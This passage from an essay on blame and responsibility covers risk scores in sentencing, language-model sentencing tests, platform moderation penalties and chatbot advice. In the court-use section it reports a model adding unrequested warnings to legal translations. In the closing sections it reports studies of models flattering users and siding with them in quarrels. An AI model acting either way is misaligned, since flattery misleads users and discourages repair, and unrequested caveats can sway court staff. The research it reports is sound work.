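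More fundamentally, people's judgments of blame may be wrong. Most moral philosophers and most legal systems think it matters whether someone could have known that they were doing harm. The people in the kidney study largely disregarded this and the models didn't, so the models' judgments were arguably better in this case. Irrelevant details can also affect how harshly people punish, and a model trained to agree with people might learn to do the same. To a hard incompatibilist, a model that matched people's views of how much blame offenders deserve would be repeating a very common mistake.

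Disagreement with the psychologists is not in itself evidence of insight. The smallest models disagreed with them most, probably because they didn't understand the stories.

Agreement with people's judgments is the right standard when a model is asked what other people will think. If Daniel wants to know how his former colleagues will see the threats, a good answer predicts their reactions, fair or not. If he wants to know whether he is to blame, there are better tests. The model's judgment shouldn't change when only the wording or the person's name changes. It should change if the person had a seizure, had a gun to their head or if nobody could have foreseen the danger. Nearly every theory of responsibility treats these cases alike, so a model that gets them wrong is mistaken whichever view of free will is correct.

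Where people or philosophers still disagree, no single score can count as correct, so a system can describe the disagreement instead. In the kidney case, it could report that about two in three people in one study would give the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit and that most of the others would draw lots, and then explain each side's reasons.

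## Support for courts

If a court convicts Daniel, it must still choose a sentence. The judge will want to know how culpable he was, which depends on what he did and what he was capable of that night. The judge may also want a risk assessment, an estimate of how likely he is to offend again.

Some facts, such as a long record of violence, usually make an offender seem both more to blame and more dangerous. But youth and childhood abuse can lower culpability while raising the predicted risk, and Daniel's earlier restraint raises his culpability while lowering his predicted risk.

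Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, describe a 1977 Florida death penalty case in which the judge accepted that the defendant's serious mental illness reduced his blame, but sentenced him to death partly because he had committed the crime in such a horrific way. Florida's Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the horror was a direct result of the illness. Stevenson and Slobogin agree. In their view, a fact such as illness or youth can make someone less blameworthy and more dangerous, but it can't also make them more blameworthy.

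### Youth in a risk score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that several US states use for decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its formula is secret, so Stevenson and Slobogin worked backward from the scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They measured how much of the variation in violent reoffending scores each kind of information could explain.

| Information about the defendant | Variation in scores explained |
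|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
| Current charge and criminal history | about 20% |
| Gender and race | 10% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All of the above | 72% |

The average 18-year-old scored twice as high as the average 40-year-old. Age mattered less in COMPAS's score for reoffending of any kind, where it explained 27% of the variation. Some of age's apparent influence may come from factors associated with age, such as unemployment, which the data didn't include. Stevenson and Slobogin think this makes little practical difference, since young people get higher scores either way.

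Other tools also give age a lot of weight. On Virginia's worksheet for fraud and larceny, an 18-year-old gets 21 more points than a 50-year-old, whereas three or more adult felony convictions add only 15.

Stevenson and Slobogin imagine two defendants who could easily get the same COMPAS score for violence. James is 18 and faces a charge of marijuana possession. He has a similar charge pending and once missed a court date. Carl is 40, faces a charge of aggravated assault, and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The score may be accurate for both, because violence falls steeply with age. But judges often take "high risk of violence" as a comment on someone's character, which might be fair to Carl but not to James, who has done nothing violent.

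Stevenson and Slobogin propose printing the most influential factors next to the score, so that the judge would see that James's score came mainly from his age, the pending charge and the missed court date. This is easy and sensible, but it might not make sentences more consistent, because judges already disagree about how youth should affect a sentence. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies in which 57% found that older offenders got shorter sentences and 40% found that they got longer ones. If judges learned that a score reflected a defendant's youth, some might become more lenient, while others might lock him up until he was older.

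### State v. Loomis

The leading American case on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk score. The judge sentenced him to six years in confinement followed by five years of supervision.

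Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process because he couldn't check its secret formula, it described groups of people instead of him, and it took his gender into account. The court upheld his sentence and allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, with limits. Judges may not use a risk score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether he can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

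The court explained that COMPAS predicts reoffending and identifies treatment needs, but a sentence also serves other purposes, including retribution. It therefore called risk assessment "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. It also required a written warning that the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. For example, Wisconsin's corrections department had explained that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offense.

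These limits are hard to apply. The court lets judges use a low score to help divert someone from prison, so a high score can make another person lose that chance, even if no judge cites it as the reason for the prison sentence. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, Slobogin similarly predicts that offenders with high scores will be much less likely to avoid prison or get the minimum sentence. Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may well be true, but people are not very good at knowing what influenced them.

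### Whether risk should affect a sentence

In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera (2025) argues that risk scores should not be used in punishment, however accurate or unbiased they become. The argument starts from negative retributivism, the view that guilt permits punishment but doesn't require it, and that nobody may be punished more than they deserve. Sabera would still let governments use algorithms to find the causes of crime and to plan long-term prevention, such as education and efforts to reduce poverty, as long as this respected people's rights.

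The cap explains why a court can't add two years to Daniel's sentence because he is likely to reoffend, but not why it can't take two years off because he is unlikely to. Sabera can answer that the theory also requires harsher punishments for more serious crimes. If judges gave discounts for low risk, a low-risk robber might serve less time than a high-risk shoplifter. But a small discount would rarely have that effect, so the argument is stronger against large discounts than small ones.

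Sabera also appeals to a right to be treated as an individual, which requires the state to respect that people make their own choices. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues instead that this right protects each person's claim to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. She denies that it is a right to personalized treatment. A tool that uses a hundred facts about Daniel tailors its prediction to him more closely than a judge who considers five, and he might be worse off for it. She objects that his score is based on how often *other people* like him were arrested again. On her account, the state may not burden Daniel for what those people did.

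Jorgensen doesn't reject prediction altogether, but she sets three conditions for using a fact about someone as a predictor:

- **Control:** people must be able to avoid having the feature by their own choices.
- **Transparency:** the public must know that the law uses it, so that people can act on this knowledge and criticize it.
- **Burdens:** if using it imposes extra costs that some people can't avoid, those same people must gain more from its use than they lose.

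Daniel's age and the abuse he suffered don't meet the first condition, but his earlier posts could. Jorgensen concludes that her conditions rule out most current uses of risk tools for bail and street crime, though they might permit some for white-collar crime.

Jorgensen's conditions would also remove some of the most useful information, including age. She reports that COMPAS, which can use up to 137 facts about a person, is correct about 68% of the time, and that a crude formula using only age and number of previous convictions does better. She can accept losing this information because she thinks fairness to each person comes before efficiency.

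Sabera replies that the control condition protects people less than it seems to. Whom someone befriends seems to be up to them, but a person who grew up in a neighborhood with a lot of crime is more likely to have friends with arrest records. A hard incompatibilist would say the same about every choice. But Jorgensen only needs people to be able to avoid things in the ordinary sense, because she wants to let them foresee and escape the law's attention. In that sense, Daniel could have avoided writing his earlier posts but could not have avoided being 24.

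Hard incompatibilists reverse the priorities of negative retributivism. They want courts to consider how dangerous a person is and what care they need, as in Caruso's quarantine model. They might find more use for a COMPAS report's separate needs assessment, which Loomis didn't challenge, than for its risk scores. The assessment covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for drug problems. A court could use it to help Daniel find a job, which might make him less likely to reoffend.

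Young offenders are a difficult case for people who reject desert. A retributivist can weigh James's lesser blame against the danger he poses and give him a lighter sentence. Someone who rejects desert can't reduce his sentence for that reason, and so might have to treat James and Carl alike if they really posed the same risk. The best reply is that the state may use only the least restrictive measure that works. An 18-year-old with no history of violence probably needs much less than prison, and the court can review his case often because his risk is likely to fall as he gets older.

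### Language models as sentencers

COMPAS gives a number and leaves the sentence to the judge. A language model can read the whole file and propose a sentence, and researchers have begun to test how well models do this. Hu, Xue and colleagues reported the largest of these tests in *LLMs on Trial* (2025). They gave 16 models case descriptions based on 1,100 Chinese court judgments, changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. This produced 177,100 versions. They left out cases in which the detail could properly affect the sentence, as occupation legally may when an official takes a bribe.

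Changing a detail often changed the sentence. Some of this was inconsistency, with no pattern in who gained, but some was bias, where a detail systematically raised or lowered sentences. The bias was stronger for personal characteristics than for other details. Larger and newer models were not clearly fairer.

The models whose sentences came closest to those of the real judges also tended to be more biased. They had probably learned the judges' biases along with their sentencing habits, though the correlation doesn't prove it. If so, training a model to imitate past sentences more closely could make it less fair.

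In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) ran a much smaller test on five models from 2025, usually asking each question ten times. In one story, an employee steals from patients. DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced a doctor to an average of 3.14 years and a receptionist to 2.08 years for the same theft. Three other models hardly distinguished between the two, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer. Liu counts the doctor's longer sentence as bias, but patients arguably trust a doctor more, which would make the doctor's theft a worse betrayal.

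The inconsistency is harder to defend. Liu also asked the models to rate how likely a death sentence was in a case where an expert testified about the defendant's mental state. Their ratings ranged from 3 to 9 on a ten-point scale, though the expert's university made little difference. Two defendants with identical files could get very different advice. A court could reduce this problem by running the model many times and averaging the results, but this would not reduce bias.

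The lawyers' skill matters too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which some models argued real legal disputes and others judged them. The arguments swayed every judge model to some extent. The effect was usually largest when the advocates were unevenly matched, with GPT-5.1 arguing against the older GPT-4o. A good judge should respond to good arguments, but if the prosecution could afford a better model than Daniel's lawyer, his sentence might depend partly on that difference.

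Models also make mistakes about who is dangerous. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o mini which defendants were most likely to reoffend. Its explanations mostly cited past arrests and convictions, which did not predict reoffending in that group, and its answers added no predictive value beyond the ordinary data. GPT-4o mini is small and fairly old, so stronger models may do better. But its explanations would have sounded reasonable to a judge, who would have had no way to tell they were wrong in this case.

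The models in these experiments recommended a sentence, gave a verdict or made a forecast. The experiments don't show whether a model that recommends three years for Daniel can distinguish how much of that time is for blame and how much is for the danger he poses.

### What courts use AI for

Jorgensen wrote in 2021 that most jurisdictions in the United States used statistical risk tools for decisions before trial, and that courts and parole boards also used them after conviction.

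The best-documented uses of language models are more modest. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges and clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summarize short passages. The staff know the languages, so they can check the results. *Critical Case Studies* (Council on Criminal Justice, 2026) reports that police departments in the United States are beginning to use AI to draft incident reports from body-camera audio. Some public defenders are considering general-purpose AI tools to do research, review documents and draft motions.

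Even these tasks can affect blame. Daniel looks worse if a police report quotes his threats but leaves out the pile-on, or if a summary omits his lost sleep. Models can also add moral comments that nobody asked for. When Wuhrmann and colleagues had open models translate some of the most disturbing passages in Swiss criminal rulings, Gemma 4 added a warning or caveat to about a quarter of its translations. The researchers worry that court staff could see such remarks as attempts to influence how they view the case.

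### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban has applied since February 2025. It doesn't cover systems that help people assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

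Police would probably have broken this rule if they had used the forecast about Daniel to single him out before he posted anything, and if the forecast relied only on his childhood, sleep and job loss. Once he has posted the threats, police have facts about his conduct to assess. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, because a developer might avoid it by adding evidence of what a person has done. Jorgensen would welcome that evidence but would still object to the use of facts the person did not choose.

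The Act permits AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, but classifies it as high-risk. Tools that help police assess the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling are also high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. According to the Act's preamble, a human must still make the final decision in court. The Act is less strict about purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments.

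These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for tools of this kind. The proposal did not suspend the ban on predictions based solely on profiling.

### Two reports on Daniel

Several facts about Daniel would affect his culpability and his predicted risk differently.

| Fact | Culpability | Predicted risk |
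|---|---|---|
| He is 24. | Slightly lower | Higher |
| Childhood abuse weakened his self-control. | Lower | Higher |
| He had slept badly all week. | Lower | Little change if he now sleeps well |
| He has lost his job. | Little change | Higher |
| He had stopped himself before. | Higher | Lower |

Suppose a tool rates culpability and risk from 0 to 10 and reports only the average. At first it gives Daniel 6 for each, so the average is 6. His lawyer then proves that the abuse badly damaged his self-control. His culpability falls to 4 and his risk rises to 8, but the average is still 6. The judge would conclude that the new evidence made no difference, although it changed both ratings.

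Setting the weights also involves a moral choice. If risk counts for 70% of the score, the same evidence raises Daniel's score from 6 to 6.8, and he may get a longer sentence because someone abused him as a child. If culpability counts for 70% instead, the evidence lowers the score to 5.2. A judge who sees only the total can't tell which theory of punishment the company has chosen.

A tool that reported 4 for culpability and 8 for risk would leave that choice to the court. A judge who accepts desert as a cap on punishment would set a fairly low maximum sentence and could use the risk score to plan prevention, such as help with Daniel's self-control. A Wisconsin judge could consider the risk score when setting the terms of Daniel's supervision, such as requiring him to stay away from the manager. Hard incompatibilists would reject the 4 as a measure of what he deserves but would want to know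 whether treatment could lower his risk.

A court needs more than two numbers. The culpability rating should come with the findings behind it, including whether Daniel could have stopped himself and the evidence for that. The risk rating should be for a specific act, over a stated period and under stated conditions. The system's original 90% forecast would be badly misleading because it covered only threats during that one bad week.

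A judge who reads both ratings together may still let the 8 for risk affect how they interpret the 4 for culpability, since people easily mistake danger for bad character. To guard against this, the court could have the judge read the culpability findings and write down the longest sentence Daniel could deserve before seeing any estimate of risk.

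## Content moderation

A forum can delete Daniel's threats without judging him. If a hacker had posted them from his account, deleting them would protect the manager just as well. But a strike on Daniel's record would then be a mistake, because strikes are for people who broke a rule. Suspending someone for breaking the rules, or publicly labeling them a rule-breaker, also treats them as answerable for what they did. So does an appeal, which gives them a chance to defend it.

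Protecting readers from offensive content may not change how people behave. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. In the second trial, filtering hid nearly all the offensive content it targeted, but neither trial changed how much offensive content people posted.

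### Meta's penalties

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, penalizes users through a system of strikes:

1. Meta removes a post that breaks its rules and decides whether to add a strike. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, this depends on how severe the content is, when the user posted it and in what context. Meta may waive the strike if it has extra context about the violation.
2. A first strike usually brings only a warning. For most less serious violations, first-time offenders can remove the strike by completing a short lesson on the rule, at most once a year.
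3. Further strikes on Facebook bring the penalties listed in Meta's *Restricting accounts*. With two to six strikes, users temporarily lose features such as posting in groups. The seventh stops them from posting anything for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week, and the tenth and any later ones for 30 days.
4. Strikes expire after a year, and a successful appeal removes them sooner. Meta disables the accounts of people who keep breaking the rules after repeated warnings and restrictions.
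5. Meta can also disable an account after a single violation if it is serious enough, such as a post that creates a genuine risk of physical harm.

Intent and context matter mainly in the first step. After that, Meta mostly counts violations, so seven misunderstandings of the rules bring the same penalty as seven deliberate violations. YouTube also gives only a warning for most first violations, explaining that "mistakes happen" and people don't necessarily mean to break the rules. After the warning, three strikes within 90 days can get a channel terminated.

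The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, ruled on a permanent ban for the first time in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. He had not quite reached the number of strikes that leads to an automatic ban, but Meta banned him because of the threats. The board agreed with the ban and added that his many earlier strikes showed he did not respond to warnings and was not committed to changing his behavior.

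The earlier strikes are weaker evidence than the board suggests. Meta had restricted his account ten times, but only by blocking live broadcasts, and the offenses described in the decision were ordinary posts. He may have ignored the restrictions because they hardly affected him. The board doubts that such restrictions work and suggests suspending people's ability to post instead.

The board also criticizes Meta for having no penalty for the most serious violations that falls between ordinary strikes and a permanent ban. It suggests a long but temporary suspension when there are mitigating factors, which might suit Daniel. It also found contradictions in Meta's published rules. One page sets a 30-day restriction after five strikes, and another sets it after ten. It is harder to blame users for ignoring the consequences of a strike if they could not find out what those were.

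### The Digital Services Act

Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The suspension must last for a reasonable time and follow a warning. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, platforms must consider at least four things:

- how many illegal items the person posted in a given period
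- what share of all their posts these were
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the person intended, "where it is possible to identify it"

Daniel intended to frighten his manager, whether or not he had the capacity to stop himself. But platforms must also consider all relevant circumstances "apparent from the information available" to them. These would probably include a pile-on in the same discussion, but not childhood abuse he had never mentioned.

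Article 23 probably wouldn't force a platform to suspend Daniel for one night of threats, since he had no earlier warning. The platform could still suspend him under its own rules, which Article 14 requires it to apply proportionately and with regard for the rights of everyone involved.

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that penalizes a user must give him a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule or law he allegedly broke, any use of automated tools, and how he can challenge the decision. Article 20 gives him at least six months to complain free of charge. If his complaint shows that his conduct doesn't warrant the penalty, the platform must reverse it. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so the platform can't leave them entirely to an AI system. Article 20 and Article 23, which covers suspensions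 for misuse, generally don't apply to very small companies, but Article 17 does.

Appeals may not always work this way in practice. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's AI has deleted accounts by mistake and that users can often appeal only through more AI. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on the journalist's case, many of them from banned users who believed no human had looked at their appeals. People with complaints are the most likely to comment, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. The board's advice is still sensible: an appeal is not effective if it sends the same information through the same automated process.

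### Penalties and explanations

The best recent evidence about penalties comes from two experiments on the gaming platform Roblox. Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025), in *In Suspense About Suspensions?*, randomly assigned rule-breakers aged 13 or over to shorter or longer suspensions and followed them for up to 26 days. The experiments excluded extremely serious violations.

| Users | Number | Suspensions compared | Broke a rule again after the shorter one | Relative reduction with the longer one |
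|---|---|---|---|---|
| First violation in a month | 511,304 | 1 hour and 1 day | 27% | 6.7% |
| Second violation in a month | 262,745 | 1 day and 3 days | 47% | 8.1% |

Longer suspensions stopped roughly two more people in every hundred from reoffending in the first experiment, and four in the second. The effect shrank over time but was still measurable after three weeks. Because the researchers started counting when the suspension began, part of the reduction probably came from keeping people off the platform for longer, not from changing how they behaved when they returned.

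Neither experiment tested a lesson or an explanation as an alternative to suspension. Meta reported in *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) that more than 2.1 million Facebook users completed one of its lessons in about three months. Of the Facebook users who answered a survey about what had happened, nearly half said they hadn't known the rule, and more than a third said Meta had misunderstood their post. Both answers excuse or deny the violation, so people facing a penalty have a reason to give them. Meta didn't report how many of these users broke a rule again.

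Most people who break a platform's rules soon stop. In *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, YouTube said that 94% of people who got a first strike never got a second. Silicon Republic reports Meta's estimate that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes don't break the rules again within 60 days. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show that the warnings worked. But they support some of the moderation professionals interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), who cautioned platforms against assuming that every rule-breaker is malicious.

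The wording and source of a removal notice may also affect whether users comply. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied 11.8 million moderation notices on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They counted users as complying if their posting didn't drop sharply afterward and their posts stopped being removed. Users complied most often when the notice came from a bot, perhaps because it felt less like a personal judgment. For harmful or illegal content, users who received longer, more elaborate messages broke the rules again more often.

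This study was observational, and bots and people probably handle different posts. More than half of the bots' notices concerned problems such as an account being too new, which are hardly moral wrongs. Bots did better even within each type of violation, but they may still get the clearer cases. Moderators may also write longer messages to people who are already causing trouble, so the results don't show that a long explanation would make Daniel behave worse.

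No large trial seems to have compared suspensions with a restorative process, in which Daniel might hear how the threats affected the manager and agree on how to make amends. The evidence suggests that somewhat longer suspensions slightly reduce repeat violations and that many people stop after a warning. It doesn't show whether education works better or worse than penalties.

### Detecting intent

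Many platform rules depend on what an author meant. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems for detecting abuse and finds that they typically do little to capture intent. One reason is their training data. The review's appendix, *Summary of datasets*, lists two hate speech datasets from 2016 that contain tweets without context. A system trained only on such data can't learn to recognize when someone is answering a provocation.

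Slurs are a well-studied example. Members of a targeted group sometimes use them in a friendly or defiant way, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that moderation systems frequently flag this use as abuse. Members of these groups also differ in their attitudes toward such language, so even a system that understood the context would not always have one correct answer to learn.

Irony and exaggeration are similarly hard to moderate. The Oversight Board has found in earlier cases that some political threats are figurative and that Meta should allow those. If Daniel's posts were a private joke with his manager, a moderator would need to see their old conversations to recognize the joke.

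Current language models can read a whole discussion, which should help. But in the study by Yu and colleagues, many models agreed with psychologists less often when the person in the story might have an excuse. No large test seems to have measured how well the newest models distinguish a provoked threat from an unprovoked one.

### What each view needs to know about Daniel

Someone who wants the suspension to match what Daniel deserves needs to know whether he wrote the posts, whether he knew the rule and meant to frighten the manager, and how badly other users had provoked him. Most of this information could be in the discussion itself. The chance that he will do it again would not affect the length of the suspension. The users who joined the pile-on should also get penalties for what they wrote, however many there were.

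A compatibilist also needs evidence that Daniel could have held back that night. Threats he typed and then deleted would be better evidence than his conduct in earlier arguments, but a forum would have them only if it recorded what people type before posting.

Someone concerned only with prevention would look for the measure that stops the threats with the least burden on Daniel. A warning might be enough. A suspension might fail if he can simply open another account. In two experiments on Roblox, a longer suspension reduced reoffending by only about a third and a quarter compared with a shorter one, even while the longer suspension was still running and the shorter one had ended. Gleason and colleagues think users were switching to other accounts. Blocking all contact with the manager might therefore protect him better than a longer suspension.

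Setting penalties to prevent violations could also produce odd results. In the first Roblox experiment, the longer suspension reduced reoffending by 12.6% among people with no earlier violations, but by only 4.4% among those with five or more. A platform that considered only these percentages might give its longest suspensions to first-time offenders, who usually seem least to blame. To prevent the most violations, a platform would also have to consider how often each group reoffends, since a small percentage reduction among frequent offenders can prevent many violations.

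### Penalizing people for a prediction

In February 2026 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account that had posted nothing except its profile picture, which showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement. The account's name contained a racial slur. Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board because it is hard to judge when such details show that someone intends to use an account to break the rules. The board announced the case in December, in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), and has not yet decided it.

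The picture and the name already broke Meta's rules, so Meta was not acting on a prediction alone. But it could have removed both and left the account open. If it banned the user because of what they would probably post next, part of the penalty was for something they hadn't done.

The forum has even less reason to penalize Daniel over a forecast before he posts anything. It could still slow the pile-on or show everyone in the discussion a reminder about threats, because neither would mean accusing him of anything. If the system had evidence that he was likely to attack the manager, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act might require the forum to tell the police. That duty covers suspected crimes against someone's life or safety, whether they have already happened or are likely to happen.

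Predictions can also affect penalties after someone breaks a rule. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) notes that no measure works equally well for everyone and cites this as support for gradual, personalized moderation. If two people post the same threat, a platform might warn the one who is likely to listen and suspend the other for a month. The second person would then get a harsher penalty because of a prediction. A fairer system would base the maximum penalty on what each person did and use predictions only to choose a milder one.

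### Inferring private facts in order to excuse people

The forum can be lenient because of Daniel's childhood or his lost sleep only if it knows about them. A platform that wants to excuse more people therefore has reason to collect more information about them. A system might infer the lost sleep from the times of Daniel's posts, and the abuse from something he wrote years ago in a support group. *Categorization of features considered by the detection models* (2025), another appendix to the review of intent, notes that information about a user's account may help reveal what the user meant.

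This would be unfair to people who guard their privacy, because they would be excused less often than people who share everything. The inferences could also be wrong. And if the forum shortened Daniel's suspension because it believed he had been abused, Article 17 would require it to list that among the facts it relied on, so he might read a stranger's guess about a very painful part of his life in a routine notice.

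The Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect children, but Article 28 says this doesn't oblige them to process extra personal data to find out who is a child. A forum could take the same approach to excuses by considering what is visible in the discussion and letting Daniel decide whether to mention anything else in an appeal. The Oversight Board recommends letting users give written reasons when they appeal.

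This also has drawbacks, because some people will lie and others will be too ashamed to mention what would help them. The forum could accept a general statement that he was in a crisis, without demanding medical records, when only a shorter suspension is at stake. If he does mention the abuse, the forum should use that information only to decide his appeal and keep it out of any risk score, where it could count against him.

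## Personal advice

A chatbot's advice may affect whether people apologize, forgive someone or stop feeling guilty, even though the chatbot can't ban or imprison anyone. The morning after the threats, Daniel might ask it whether he did wrong, and his manager might ask it how to think about him. The driver who hit a cyclist during a first, unforeseeable seizure might tell it that the crash was all their own fault.

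The driver needs to hear the causal explanation because it shows that they are not to blame. Sympathy alone would leave them still believing they were at fault. Explaining Daniel's behavior to him is riskier. If the chatbot tells him that exhaustion made it harder to stop, he may understand himself better and decide to stay off the forum when he hasn't slept. But he may also blame the threats on a bad week to avoid answering for them. A compatibilist would accept that excuse only if the facts showed that he didn't know what he was doing or couldn't stop.

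### How often models side with their users

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to approve of its user, even when others would criticize the user's conduct. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measured it with posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Another model checked whether each answer validated the writer's feelings, avoided clear guidance, or accepted the writer's description of the situation without question. On average, the models did these things 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters did.

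One writer had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be broke. GPT-4o replied that the writer was not in the wrong, because the deception seemed to come from "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The motive may have been real, but GPT-4o treated an explanation of the lie as a justification.

*ELEPHANT* also took 1,591 posts where readers had cleared the writer, and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's point of view. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of the pairs of stories. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project that audited this test, reports that DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, cleared both sides less often.

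Newer models are still sycophantic, and most are more so in the apps that the public uses. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the tests in four companies' chat apps and through the programming interfaces that developers use. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic across all four measures combined.

| Model | Chat app | Developer interface |
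|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These totals include gentle wording, which can be ordinary politeness. But ChatGPT also cleared both sides of a quarrel more often in the app than through the developer interface, by 24 percentage points. DeepSeek did so less often in the app (43% of pairs) than through the developer interface (82%). Most studies of sycophancy use developer interfaces, so they probably understate how much of it many users see.

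### Effects on apologies

Flattering advice seems to make people less willing to put things right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being someone who had described a quarrel on Reddit and been judged in the wrong by readers. They read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticized it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved of their conduct or criticized it. The table compares people who got approval with those who got criticism.

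| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labeled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Yet participants rated the approving replies as better advice and were 13% more inclined to use the same system again. A company that trains its chatbot to please users may therefore make it worse at giving personal advice.

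The experiments included no neutral reply, so they don't show how much of the difference came from approval making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them think again. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. A warm tone made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a chatbot can probably tell Daniel kindly that he did wrong.

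### Sycophancy or reluctance to blame

A model might have a defensible reason for rarely blaming its users, such as hard incompatibilism or having too little information to judge. We can test this by checking whether it excuses the other party as readily as the user. If it tells Daniel that his bad week excuses him, it should tell the manager the same about a bad week of his own.

Clearing both sides of a quarrel doesn't prove that a model is showing favoritism, because a model that never blamed anyone would always do the same. A careful adviser might also clear each person after hearing only that person's account, since people leave out facts that make them look bad.

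*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a proper test. Seven models were shown 200 posts from the same forum, first as a story about an unnamed narrator and then as a message from the user. The models were generally willing to blame the narrator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the narrator in the wrong in 94% of the stories, and even the most lenient model did so in 58%. But when the same words came from the user, the models dropped between 28% (Claude) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of these critical judgments. They rarely blamed the user after excusing the narrator.

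In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as someone who had been a jerk in college, kept quiet about the connection and pushed the other jurors to convict. A model called this highly unethical when the juror was a stranger, but when the juror was the user, it wrote that "it might have been beneficial" to disclose the connection.

Part of this gap may come from the instructions. The researchers asked the models to comment on the narrator's actions but made no such request about the user's message, and people also say less about someone's faults when nobody has asked them to. Christian and Mazor (2026) avoided this problem in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning. They gave the model both people's accounts and asked whose side it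 would take, changing only which account was labeled "my side". A fair judge would side with the same person after the swap. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 also favored the user on average, though it leaned the other way in a minority of disputes.

Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user. Hiding which side was the user's worked better. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", asked a fresh copy of the model the question, and showed the copy's verdict to the original. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict in 79% of cases, but slightly more often when the verdict favored the user. The models tested are old by now, but anyone can repeat the test by describing a quarrel fairly from both sides and not saying which side is theirs.

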